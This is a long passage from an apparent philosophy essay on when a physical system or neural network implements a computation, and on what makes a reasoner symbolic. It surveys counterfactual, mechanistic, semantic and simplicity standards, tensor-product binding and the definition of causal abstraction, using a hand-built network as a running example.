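Under counterfactual standards, what a system computes during a run can depend on parts that do nothing during that run. Tim Maudlin used this consequence in 1989 to argue against computational theories of the mind, with an imaginary machine he called Olympia. Chalmers illustrates the worry with a case in which someone blocks a connection in an inactive part of the system. Everything that happens stays the same, but a conditional about what would have happened becomes false, so the system no longer implements the same automaton. Maudlin thought it implausible that this could change the system's conscious experience. Chalmers did not try to settle the matter in 1996, but he insisted that such conditionals are part of what it is to have a computational organisation.

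*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) makes a similar argument using an example from Alan Turing. A wheel clicks through three positions unless someone applies a brake. If the brake can be on or off, each position has two possible successors. But if we know that the brake stays off, the wheel goes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, and Putnam's construction can match that sequence to the states of a rock. The same holds for any program once its input is fixed.

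Bishop then imagines a robot whose program supposedly gives it the experience of seeing a red square. While the square stays in front of the robot, someone deletes the program branches that the robot does not take, one at a time, until it can follow only one sequence of states. If the original robot had an experience and the final one has none, some deletion must have made the difference, even though it removed only steps that the robot was never going to take. Bishop finds this implausible and concludes that both robots have the same experience. Any open system would then have it too, because one can map the same sequence of states onto it.

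Chalmers objected that the final robot, unlike the original, is not sensitive to its input. Bishop answers with a robot whose program is intact but whose camera has failed, so the stored image always shows a red square. This robot can't respond to its surroundings either, but its program reads the same data and runs as before, so Bishop sees no reason for its experience to change. Chalmers could reply that the intact program would still respond differently if the stored image changed, while the final robot would not.

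Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to keep a computational theory of consciousness without making experience depend on idle parts. He says the problem is that consciousness depends on activity while computation depends on structure. On his dispositional theory, the activity of computation depends only on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that implements it, so extra structure is unnecessary. An ordinary disposition shows how this differs from a counterfactual account. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it would not break if dropped. Similarly, blocking an idle connection can change what a system would do without changing the dispositions of its active parts.

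The idle parts of the hand-built network matter for a more practical reason, which is that the network needs them for other inputs. On the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the third hidden unit is nonzero. If we delete the other three units, the output stays at 0.01 and the answer is still no. But on triangle, square, triangle, triangle, the full network correctly answers no, while the reduced network outputs zero and wrongly answers yes. The two networks had the same activity on the first input, but only the full network can check whether the first pair matches.

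## Standards that add mechanism, meaning or simplicity

Causal and counterfactual standards still admit some odd cases, such as the rock under the reliable lamp and Shagrir's gate that computes both AND and OR. Some philosophers have therefore added requirements about what the parts of a system are for, what its states represent, or how complicated the mapping may be. Others think the loose standard was good enough.

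### Parts with a job to do

Biologists explain digestion by dividing the digestive system into organs, working out what each one does, and showing how their arrangement produces the result. Piccinini (2007), in *Computing Mechanisms*, argued that computational explanations work the same way. A calculator consists of processors, memory, and input and output devices. These are made of circuits, which are made of logic gates. Computational explanation stops at the gates because they have no smaller parts that compute.

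On this mechanistic account, a system computes if its function is to turn strings of digits into other strings according to a general rule. A digit here is a physical state of one of a finite number of types. Two voltages are the same digit if the gates respond to both in the same way. This gives a reason to group physical states one way rather than another, which the simple mapping account lacked. The parts of a computer that process digits settle only into states that count as digits. No part of Putnam's rock settles into his state a or responds in the same way to the conditions he grouped together as that state.

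The arrangement of the parts matters too. Piccinini describes a circuit that adds two four-digit binary numbers. It adds the first pair of digits, passes any carry to the second pair, and so on. If the carry arrives too late, the answer is wrong, even though every gate works.

Piccinini later extended the account beyond digits to any "vehicle", meaning a state or quantity that a system processes. Computation must be medium-independent, so its rule can refer to differences between vehicles but not to what they are made of. In *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, Fuentes explains this with two of Piccinini's examples. A mousetrap can be built from springs or from a laser and a cage, but it isn't medium-independent because it has to act on a mouse. A device that raises one number to the power of another is medium-independent, since it can use any material with enough distinguishable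 states to stand for the numbers.

The word "function" here means a job, which philosophers call a teleological or proper function. Fuentes quotes Piccinini's 2020 definition, under which a type of thing has a function if performing it regularly contributes to a goal of organisms. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise, because only the pumping helps the animal survive. Artefacts get their functions from the goals of the people who use them.

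On the mechanistic account, planets and weather systems do not compute because they have no functions. The stomach has a function, but that function is to break down particular chemicals, so it does not compute either. The account also allows for errors. If a broken calculator gives 5 for 2 + 2, the causal account implies that it has computed some other function. The mechanistic account implies that it has failed to add correctly, which is closer to how engineers describe it.

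Shagrir thinks the account relies too heavily on teleological function to rule out systems that don't compute. Every physical process has some medium-independent description, and Shagrir imagines that certain points of equilibrium in the stomach might help keep the animal healthy. He still would not call the stomach a computer. He also asks why the function of early vision should be to compute a mathematical operation when it could simply be to detect edges. If the function is to detect edges, the account depends on meaning after all. Another critic, Corey Maley, objects that a cylinder lock responds only to the shape of its key, so it too seems to process medium-independent vehicles.

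Another objection is that computational descriptions are too abstract to include the physical detail that a mechanistic explanation needs. Fuentes replies that an explanation in terms of general parts, such as logic gates, is still mechanistic if every sub-process it mentions matches one that each real implementation performs. This condition distinguishes a description of how a system actually produces its answers from one of how it might produce them.

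### Components and functions in a trained network

In the hand-built network for the equality puzzle, the third and fourth hidden units look like a component whose function is to compare the second pair. The lookup table has no such component. Piccinini treats lookup tables as borderline cases of computation, but even if this one computes, it does so without making three checks.

However, units are not components in the way that gates are, because when a network runs on a computer, its units are numbers in memory, and one memory cell may hold several of them in turn. The mechanistic account can allow for this. Piccinini notes that the parts of a string need not be neighbours, since a computer may store a long string in scattered registers and track its order with a list of addresses. The component is harder to identify when a trained network spreads one variable over hundreds of units that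 also carry other variables.

Functions raise a different problem, because what counts as an error depends on whose goal sets the function. The engineers who train a language model adjust its weights to predict the next word, the company that sells it wants it to answer questions, and a user may want a poem. The hand-built network has the same problem on the input (200, 0, 1, 0), where it answers no although neither pair matches. Without any change to the network, that answer is a mistake if its function is to solve the equality puzzle and correct if its function is to evaluate the formula in its weights.

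One could define the functions of a network's inner parts by their history. Training keeps changes that reduce errors, so a part that compares two items may exist because comparing them reduced errors. Marcin Miłkowski's version of the mechanistic account makes a similar appeal to natural selection, according to *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026). But someone could set the same weights by hand. On a purely historical view, the parts of the two networks could then have different functions although they behave identically. Piccinini rejects historical theories of function for a related reason. He thinks computation depends on what a system's parts can do now.

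In *Computing Mechanisms Without Proper Functions* (2018), Joe Dewhurst proposed dropping teleological functions from the account. He borrowed Carl Craver's idea that a part has a function relative to an explanatory perspective, which is roughly what someone is trying to explain. The system's physical structure still limits which functions it can be given, so a rock does not compute everything. This suits research on networks, because one can ask how a network solves a puzzle without first settling what the network is for. The drawback is that whether the answer to (200, 0, 1, 0) is an error now depends on the perspective. Piccinini had ruled out such theories because he wanted facts about computation to be independent of observers.

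### States that represent something

The semantic account adds a requirement about meaning instead of function. A mapping may use only physical states that represent something, a view the philosopher Jerry Fodor summarized in 1981 as "no computation without representation". This excludes the rock, because its temperatures do not represent anything.

A simple logic gate shows why meaning might matter. Suppose it outputs 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for "true", the gate computes AND. If 0 volts stands for "true", the output is true whenever at least one input is true, so the same gate computes OR. Sprevak argued in 2010 that what the voltages represent therefore helps determine which computation the gate performs.

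Shagrir has a more demanding version, in which even the grouping of voltages changes. He feeds the same two inputs to his earlier gate and to a second one, whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If only high voltages count as 1, the first gate computes AND and the second computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1. Together they add two binary digits. When both inputs are high, for example, the outputs are high and medium, which stand for 1 and 0, or two in binary. If medium voltages also count as 1, the same two gates both compute OR, and those high and medium outputs both stand for 1.

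Suppose one person uses this machine to add, while another adds with a machine that has only the first of these two structures. Shagrir thinks we should say both machines perform the same computation. If the first person later uses their machine for a task that relies on the two OR gates, the machines no longer perform the same computation, although neither has changed physically. So something besides internal structure must determine which computation a machine performs, and Shagrir argues that this is at least partly what its states represent.

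Some mechanists, including Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo, reply that computation belongs to a more basic level. On this view, the machine always performs the same three-valued operation, and people use it in different ways. This avoids appealing to meaning, but the three-valued description contains no sums, so it does not by itself explain how the machine adds.

The most common objection to the semantic account is that some computations represent nothing. Michael Rescorla gives the example of a vending machine that takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins and has three internal states. He argues that a machine can implement this automaton even if nobody interprets its states. Shagrir agrees that the machine implements the automaton but denies that it computes, because he thinks computation requires representation as well as implementation. Another objection is that mathematicians can develop computability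 theory without saying what any symbol means. Shagrir answers that a theory can study the formal properties of computations without settling what makes something a computation.

The account also needs a theory of what gives states their content, which philosophers disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes those who think content is only a useful way of talking, those who think it is real but irreducible, and those who hope to explain it in non-semantic terms. The last group risks arguing in a circle if it explains content by computation and computation by content.

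These disagreements affect how one describes a network. Suppose that two copies of the hand-built network have the same weights, but one receives codes for shapes and the other receives codes for musical notes. On an externalist view, where content depends on the surroundings, their states represent different things. Frances Egan holds that the contents relevant to computation are mathematical, so on her view both copies compare numbers. Even within one copy, more than one reading may be possible. We read B2 as "these two items are the same", but its units are nonzero when the items differ, so one could equally read them as "these two items are different". The final check tests whether the two verdicts agree, so it works under either reading, and the choice does not change what the algorithm predicts.

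### Limits on how complicated the mapping may be

Putnam's mapping looks suspicious partly because it is a long list. Tyler Millhouse turned this suspicion into a criterion in 2019. He argued that we should prefer the mapping that takes the shortest program to compute, where the program takes a physical description of a system and returns a computational one. A program for Putnam's rock would have to list which physical conditions count as a and which as b, and the list would grow with every minute of the run. The rule for B2 is one line, "are the third and fourth units equal?", and it covers every input.

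Requiring a simple mapping does not exclude every trivial case. The warming rock that "runs" a NOT gate also has a short mapping, in which even temperatures count as 0 and odd ones as 1. Simplicity is a matter of degree, too, so someone still has to decide how short the mapping must be.

A standard can require simplicity in the algorithm as well as in the mapping. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose arrows stand for operations on data. A program implements the algorithm if one can build it by replacing each arrow with a smaller program and joining the pieces, so a program implements many algorithms, some more detailed than others. For example, one version of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor uses repeated subtraction, while another takes a remainder without specifying how to find it. A program that finds remainders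 by repeated subtraction implements both.

A neural network's full list of weights would also count as an algorithm, though it would not explain much. Seiller therefore introduces succinct algorithms, whose size must become a negligible fraction of the program's size as programs get larger. He concludes that the proportion of programs with a succinct algorithm tends to zero, because there are far fewer short descriptions than programs. For example, there are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2^101 descriptions of 100 bits or less, so they could describe fewer than one string in 10^270.

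This argument requires a fixed procedure for turning each algorithm into a program, which Seiller mentions when he connects succinctness to data compression. Without it, the one-step algorithm "do the whole task" would be a succinct algorithm for every program, because one could replace its single arrow with the entire program. With it, a typical large program implements no short algorithm, whereas Putnam's theorem implies that every system implements every algorithm on the simple mapping account. Seiller infers that we should not expect a succinct algorithm in a network with generic weights. But training does not choose weights at random, so the result leaves open how many trained networks have succinct algorithms.

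### Mappings that do the work themselves

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a different limit in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Suppose someone says a waterfall plays chess. To get a move from it, we would have to translate a chess position into a state of the water and a later state back into a move. The water's motion doesn't depend on the rules of chess, so the translation would have to work out the move. Aaronson's test is whether a chess program with access to the waterfall would be any more efficient than one without it. If not, we could remove the waterfall without losing anything.

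The rival circuit from the equality puzzle, which compares the first item with the third and the second with the fourth, shows why this differs from simplicity. If we count the input units as part of the network's state, we can define D1 by a simple rule that checks whether the first and third inputs are equal. But then the rule makes the comparison, and the network only supplies a copy of the inputs. The rule for B2 uses subtractions that the network has already made, though it still has to check whether the results are zero, so the mapping does some of the computation. With a task this easy, it is hard to say how much computation in the mapping is too much. The question becomes serious when researchers use a powerful program to find the mapping, because that program might be able to solve the whole task.

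### The robust mapping account

Neal Anderson and Piccinini set out a standard in 2024 that combines several of these ideas. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains it, a system implements a computation only if three conditions hold:

- For each value of each variable in the computation, some part of the system has physical states that map onto that value.
- Whenever one physical state leads to another, the matching computational states follow each other in the same way.
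- Each physical state carries exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps onto.

The rock that warms in the morning sun meets the first two conditions but fails the one about information, because its exact temperature shows whether a 0 is the first or the second, and the state alone does not. A real NOT gate with feedback has about the same voltage each time it outputs 0, so no one can tell from the voltage how many steps have passed. The rock under the reliable lamp passed the counterfactual test but fails the information condition for the same reason as the rock in the sun.

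This condition may also answer Shagrir. If his first gate has a low output, both inputs must have been low, but an AND gate's output of 0 is compatible with three pairs of inputs. The voltage therefore carries more information about earlier steps than the 0 does, and the AND reading fails. The OR reading fails too, because a high output means both inputs were high, so only the three-valued description remains. Anderson and Piccinini likewise argue that claims of indeterminate computation violate their condition.

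Applied this strictly, however, the condition also excludes the hand-built network. If its third and fourth units hold (1, 0), the third item was a triangle and the fourth a square, whereas "B2 is 0" means only that they differed. We could relax the condition so that only the effect on later steps counts. The network then passes for triangles and squares, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) lead to the same answers. It fails if the inputs can be large numbers, because a gap of 200 can lead to a different answer from a gap of 1. The strict version would be hard for trained networks to meet, because a hidden state violates it if it keeps any input detail that the algorithm has discarded.

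### Accepting many computations

Some philosophers respond to the triviality arguments without tightening the definition. Curtis-Trudel compares computing to counting. Gottlob Frege pointed out that a pile of playing cards has no number until we say what we are counting, because we could count it as 52 cards or one pack, yet nobody concludes from this that counting is trivial. Curtis-Trudel argues that a system likewise implements a computation only relative to a labelling scheme, which groups its physical states and labels each group. Once we fix the scheme, it is an empirical question whether the system implements a given computation.

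This restores ordinary explanations. A laptop may take time proportional to n² to sort n numbers because it runs selection sort. If it ran mergesort, the time would grow roughly as n log n. Under some labelling of its states it does run mergesort, but not under the one engineers use. Engineers group states around 0 volts and a higher voltage because they design circuits to be stable near those two values.

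The standard then depends mainly on the reasons for choosing a scheme, and Curtis-Trudel doubts that there is an informative general account of them. For a network, one good reason is the one Copeland gave, that somebody fixed the labels before checking them on new inputs.

Schweizer, who keeps the simple mapping account, denies that running the right program is enough to have a mind. He notes that no other science has a premise like that. Geologists, for example, do not look for an abstract structure that would turn any lump of matter into a tectonic plate. He adds that nobody thinks the simple mapping account threatens electrical engineering. He thinks we should begin with abilities that need explaining, such as using language or planning, which a bucket of water does not have.

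That removes buckets and rocks from a discussion of neural networks, since they do not solve puzzles either. It does not help us choose between the circuit and the lookup table, because both solve the puzzle. Schweizer wants a computational account of the mind to specify the steps between input and output, but under the simple mapping account we can find many sets of steps in the same system.

Bishop and Nasuto take the most sceptical view, that computation is always an observer's description. Their main evidence is the gate that computes AND or OR depending on which voltage stands for "true". David Kaplan and Carl Craver, who support the mechanistic account, require a model's variables to correspond to parts of the mechanism, and the relations between the variables to correspond to causal relations. Bishop and Nasuto reply that this account still depends on an observer, because somebody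 has to choose the states and draw the boundaries of the system. They also imagine using a chess program to control a strip of coloured lights in an art installation, and argue that what the program is doing depends on how it is used.

They argue against the claim that computation produces consciousness, but they accept that computational models can be accurate and useful for prediction, and that a system has fewer consistent descriptions as it becomes more complex. The AND and OR readings predict exactly the same voltages, so no experiment could distinguish them. The circuit with B1 and B2 differs from its rival in a more important way, because the two predict different answers to new inputs.

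### What each standard would require of a network

The table applies these standards and Chalmers's causal standard to the claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. The last column gives the result for the hand-built network and the three checks.

| Standard | What the network would need | The hand-built network |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (Chalmers) | A separate part for each variable, and the right transitions for every combination of values | Passes for triangles and squares, fails for some large numbers |
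| Mechanistic (Piccinini) | Organised components whose function is to carry out the steps | Has the components; its function comes from its designers' goals |
| Mechanistic without proper functions (Dewhurst) | Components that carry out the steps, relative to what someone wants to explain | Passes if the aim is to explain how it solves the puzzle |
| Semantic (Fodor, Shagrir, Sprevak) | States that represent what the algorithm's variables stand for | Passes if its units represent sameness or difference |
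| Simplicity of the mapping (Millhouse) | A short rule for reading the variables from the hidden states | Has a one-line rule for each variable |
| Succinct algorithm (Seiller) | An algorithm much smaller than the network | Too small for the standard to mean much |
| Work done by the system (Aaronson) | A mapping that does not solve the task itself | Does the subtractions, but leaves a check for zero to the mapping |
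| Robust mapping (Anderson and Piccinini) | Hidden states that carry no more and no less information about the computation than the variables do | Fails if earlier steps count; otherwise passes for triangles and squares |
| Relative to a labelling scheme (Curtis-Trudel) | The right transitions under labels that someone has good reason to use | Passes for triangles and squares with labels taken from the puzzle |
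| Simple mapping (Schweizer) | Some mapping that matches the steps it actually takes | Passes, but so does the rival circuit |

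## What makes a reasoner symbolic

The standards in the table apply to any algorithm, symbolic or not. A network could meet most of them by implementing the 81-row lookup table for the equality puzzle, which uses no general rules. A symbolic reasoner has to apply general rules to structured representations, and many of the ideas about what that requires come from older disputes over grammar and the human mind.

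### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished rules that fit behaviour from rules that guide it. A rule fits behaviour if it truly describes it. A rule guides behaviour only if it helps cause it, and Quine added that the person must know the rule and be able to state it. He imagined two grammars of English, one old-fashioned and one streamlined, that allow exactly the same sentences. The boys at one Danish school learn English from the old grammar, and the boys at another learn it from the new one. They all end up sounding alike, so both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned from it.

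By that test, no grammar guides native speakers. The linguist Noam Chomsky, as Quine read him, held an intermediate view, that speakers unconsciously follow one set of rules rather than another that allows the same sentences. Quine was suspicious of this view but did not reject it outright. He wanted to know what could count as evidence for it. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. A list of acceptable sentences can't decide between them. Asking speakers which division is real doesn't help either if nobody can say what the question means. Quine suggested that the difference might show up in the transformations or inferences that speakers are disposed to make.

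His requirement that the rule-follower be able to state the rule works badly for neural networks. The hand-built network can't state anything, and a language model might state a rule of logic without using it.

### One cause for many inferences

In 1981 Gareth Evans proposed a way that a rule can guide someone without their having to state it. His example, which *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning* (2020) reviews, is a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences such as "John is bald". One speaker has learned the meaning of each sentence separately, while another has learned the twenty words and a rule for combining them, yet they agree about what every sentence means.

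Their understanding has different causes. The speaker who learned words relies on a single internal state connected with "John" to understand all ten sentences about John. If an injury destroys that state, the speaker loses all ten sentences together. If this speaker learns an eleventh name, they can understand ten new sentences. The speaker who learned whole sentences can lose "John is bald" and keep "John is happy", and has to learn the ten new sentences one by one. Martin Davies developed this into what he called the mirror constraint, the requirement that the causal structure inside the speaker should match the structure of the theory we say the speaker follows. For a rule of inference, one internal state must be the common cause of all the inferences the rule covers.

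Patterns of loss are not quite enough, as Davies showed with an invented case. A speaker stores the meanings of 100 sentences separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive, and we can suppose that one flows along the rows and the other down the columns. If the supply to John's row fails, the speaker loses exactly the ten sentences about John, although no state in the grid holds the meaning of "John". Davies argued that the nutrients are not sensitive to the information in the cells, so he looked at revision as well as loss. A speaker who stores word meanings and finds out that "John" refers to Harry can correct ten sentences with one change, but no change in the nutrients would correct the sentences in the grid.

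If deleting a component of a network ruins every answer of a certain kind, the component may hold the rule, or it may only keep the relevant parts running. Setting the component to a different value and getting ten answers that change to match is much better evidence that it holds the rule.

The number of revisions a speaker needs can also distinguish theories that are more alike. Suppose a third speaker has learned the same names, but has ten predicate entries that each include their own instructions for combining with a name. If the whole community starts using these sentences about yesterday instead of today, the third speaker has to revise all ten sets of instructions, while the speaker with one combining rule has to revise only that rule.

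The hand-built network only partly meets the common-cause condition. Its first two hidden units are the common cause of every verdict on the first pair. But the units for the second pair have a separate copy of the same weights, and deleting those units would not affect the first comparison. The network therefore implements all three checks without a shared rule for sameness.

Crispin Wright objected that a matching causal structure might show sensitivity only to the form of sentences, not to their meaning. *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) defends the mirror constraint and argues that Wright's own alternative presupposes it. There is also a dispute about whether these states count as knowledge. Evans accepted that they are not beliefs. Someone who believes that a food is poisonous can use that belief to avoid it, protect their family or harm an enemy, whereas a state that encodes a rule of grammar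 serves only speaking and understanding. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning* concludes that such a state isn't knowledge of any kind, and doubts that Davies has ruled out a nutrient story for revision too. Anyone who makes a claim about what a network implements can avoid the word "knowledge" but still has to answer the doubt about revision.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The common-cause condition leaves open what the rules apply to. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave an answer in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, their 1988 attack on connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks.

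"Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) compares two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The labels are only for the reader, and changing them would not affect how the network runs. The second machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. On the tape, the expression "A" is physically part of the expression "A and B". The same rule lets the machine infer "A or B or C" from "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)" without extra wiring.

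Fodor and Pylyshyn called the tape machine classical. A classical system has complex representations that contain simpler ones, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. Its processes must also respond to that structure, so the physical counterparts of the symbols cause what the system does. The system doesn't have to contain a written copy of its rules, since they can be built into the way it works. A system with built-in rules is a clear case of Quine's middle ground, where a rule guides a system that can't state it.

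Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument for classical structure was that thought is systematic. English speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might understand only one of them, because one can learn any page of a phrase book without the rest. If speakers instead build sentences from reusable parts, those who understand one sentence can understand the other, since both have the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same argument about thoughts, including those of animals. They were prepared to bet that an animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger. Inference is systematic too, so we wouldn't expect to find a mind that can infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q".

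The parts must also keep roughly the same meaning wherever they occur. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" meant something a little different in each premise, it would be hard to say why the conclusion follows.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionists faced a dilemma, which *Systematicity redux* restates. A network without structured representations can't explain why thought is systematic, while one that explains it by implementing a classical system is only an account of the hardware, not an alternative to the classical theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to the second kind of network. What they called mere implementation disappointed connectionists who wanted a new theory of the mind, but it is what someone looking for a symbolic reasoner inside a trained network hopes to find.

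### Binding roles to fillers with tensor products

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had never given up structured representation and had tried many times to build it into networks. The best-known method is in Paul Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). It represents roles and fillers as lists of numbers, multiplies every number in a filler by every number in its role, and adds together the resulting arrays for all the role-filler pairs.

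Take "John loves the girl". Let John be (1, 2) and the girl (3, 1). Let the role of lover be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of beloved (0.8, −0.6). Four units then hold the sentence:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| The girl as beloved | 2.4 | −1.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Sum | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The network holds only the bottom row. To find the lover, we multiply each pair of units by the numbers for that role and add the products. The first pair gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, and the second gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The result is (1, 2), which is John. Doing the same with the numbers for the beloved gives (3, 1), which is the girl. "The girl loves John" has a different code, (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4). If we just added John and the girl, both sentences would have the code (4, 3), and we couldn't tell who loves whom.

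If the fillers are f₁ and f₂ and the roles are r₁ and r₂, the code is T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂. Reading out the first role gives f₁(r₁ · r₁) + f₂(r₂ · r₁). This equals f₁ because the roles are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and their dot product is zero. Gerald Penn notes in *Tensor Product “Variable Binding” and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* that linear independence, a weaker condition, also allows recovery, though the numbers used to read out a role are then no longer the role's own. Three roles of two numbers each can't be linearly independent, so a network that used them would mix up some of its fillers.

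### Containing parts and being able to recover them

The four units hold 3, −1, 2 and 1, and none of these numbers represents John alone. Timothy van Gelder, in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, argued that there are two styles of compositional structure and that Fodor and Pylyshyn had considered only one. In concatenative compositionality, the whole contains its parts, as the written sentence "John loves the girl" contains the word "John". In functional compositionality, a general and reliable procedure builds the whole from its parts and another recovers them, but the parts need not be present in the whole. The prime-number code that turned a list of values into a single number is functional, and so are tensor products.

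Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that parts of this kind can't do any causal work. A classical machine that writes "A and B" has also written "A", so the "A" can affect what happens next. The network contains only the values 3, −1, 2 and 1. We could compute John's (1, 2) from them, but that list can't cause anything if nobody has computed it.

One answer is that a network can respond to the structure without first extracting the parts. Suppose a layer of fixed weights turns each pair of units (x, y) into (0.96x + 0.28y, 0.28x − 0.96y). Given the code for "John loves the girl", it produces (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4), the code for "the girl loves John". The same weights swap any two fillers, and no unit or group of units holds a filler's own vector, such as (1, 2), during the process. If we replace John with Bill in the input, Bill appears as the beloved in the output and nothing else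 changes. On an account of causation based on interventions, this result is good reason to call the filler of the lover role a cause.

The other answer is that whether a system "contains" a part depends on how we describe the system. Because the roles in this example are orthonormal, we can describe the same four units along different axes and get John's numbers followed by the girl's. Geiger and colleagues call such an invertible re-description a translation, and their theory of causal abstraction permits it. Someone who accepts the translation can say that the network contains the parts, while someone who doesn't will want a limit on how complicated a translation may be.

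Fodor and McLaughlin also argued more broadly that networks don't explain why minds are always systematic, because one could just as easily build a network that was not. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) considers a series of models offered in answer to the 1988 challenge and finds it generally unclear whether they met it. Their objection matters more for a theory of minds in general than for deciding whether one particular trained network has the structure.

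### Whether language models are classical

In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini (2025) distinguishes language-like representation from the classical version of it. Representations are language-like, at a minimum, if some parts act as subjects and predicates, these combine into simple sentences, and simple sentences combine into complex ones. The classical version adds that both the representations and the processes that operate on them are digital. Piccinini argues that what we know about neurons rules out the classical version for brains. He thinks the evidence supports a nonclassical version, in which some neural representations mirror part of the structure of language, but the brain processes them nondigitally and responds to many features besides their syntax.

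Piccinini's argument about neurons does not carry over to language models, which run on digital chips. But the chips don't make a language model classical, because that depends on the level at which the system has representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the converse point about the VAX, a computer of their day, which was a network of switching elements at one level and a symbol processor at another. A language model reads and writes words from a fixed vocabulary, which are digital in Piccinini's sense, but its hidden states vary almost continuously. A model that reasoned with sentence-like structures in its hidden states would therefore probably count on his scheme as nonclassical, but still as having a language of thought.

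Current models also differ from the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. They argued that a network can't gain memory without new units and connections, which make it a different machine. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which keep a hidden state for every word or word fragment in the text and use the same weights at every position. A longer text gives such a model more hidden states, up to some limit, without changing its weights.

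The words of a sentence also start out in separate places, much as they do on a tape, but the model has to compute their roles and keep track of them. John is the lover in both "John loves the girl" and "the girl is loved by John", even though his position changes. The hidden state for "slower" changes with the words before it, so if the model follows the inference about turtles by rule, something within those states must stay the same.

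### Marks to test for

These arguments suggest four marks of a symbolic reasoner that researchers can look for in a network, though the marks are not fully settled.

Variable binding is the least controversial criterion. A system that applies a rule to "P and Q" must keep track of what P and Q currently stand for (their fillers), and an experimenter should be able to change one filler without changing the other. Researchers disagree about what form the fillers must take. Fodor and McLaughlin would want them to be present as separate parts, while van Gelder and Smolensky would accept fillers that the system can recover or use.

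A symbolic rule should also work equally well for any content, whether turtles, Ferraris or made-up words. The hand-built network fails this test on (200, 0, 1, 0), where the size of a gap changes the answer. How strictly to apply the test is an open question. Even Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a mind might manage a short inference and fail at a longer one of the same logical type. If Piccinini is right that neural processing depends on much more than syntax, requiring a reasoner to ignore content completely would exclude people too.

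Evans and Davies's condition leads to a test for reuse, which is whether changing one mechanism changes every inference that the rule covers. Requiring this seems too strict. Compilers often paste a separate copy of a short routine into each place that uses it, so that the program runs faster. Those steps then have no common cause, but few people would say that the program had stopped manipulating symbols. Separate copies are still evidence against the claim that a network has learned one general rule, because training could have produced each copy independently, and then nothing guarantees that the network will handle a case without a copy.

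Recombination is the easiest mark of a symbolic reasoner to test from behavior alone, and the most disputed as evidence. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that only classical structure could explain it, but defenders of tensor products disagree. Natural language isn't perfectly systematic, since knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" isn't enough to work out that "kicked the bucket" can mean "died". A language model's training text may also have contained both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", so a model that had only memorized phrases could pass the test. A fair test needs to combine familiar parts in ways the model has never seen.

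## Theorems about mapping algorithms onto networks

Anyone who claims that a network runs an algorithm, symbolic or not, has to explain how the algorithm's variables correspond to the network's hidden states. Researchers often define this correspondence as causal abstraction, in which interventions on a simple model match corresponding interventions on a detailed one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues propose causal abstraction as the theoretical foundation for this kind of research. Because the definition is mathematical, one can prove when such a correspondence exists. A 2025 theorem, which closely resembles Putnam's, states that if nothing limits the correspondence, almost any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task.

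### The definition

Let L be the detailed model, such as a network, and H the simple one, such as the circuit with three checks. Run(L) is the list of values of all of L's variables when L runs, and L_i is L after an intervention i. Supplying an input counts as an intervention because it sets the input variables.

An abstraction consists of two maps. One, τ, turns a full list of values in L into a full list of values in H. The other, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. For every intervention i that ω covers, the maps must satisfy

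τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same list as translating the intervention and then running the circuit. Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this notion in 2017 and called it an exact transformation.

The earlier intervention on the hand-built network, which set its third and fourth units to (0, 0), satisfies this equation. On the left, τ maps the network's state to B1 = 1, B2 = 1 and C = 1. On the right, ω(i) sets B2 to 1, and the circuit produces the same three values.

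The equation allows τ to compute each variable of H from the whole network. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of H has its own group of variables in L, and a separate function computes its value from that group. The groups don't overlap, and some variables in L may belong to no group. The mapping for B2 in the hand-built network has this form, which is close to Chalmers's requirement of a separate region for each component.

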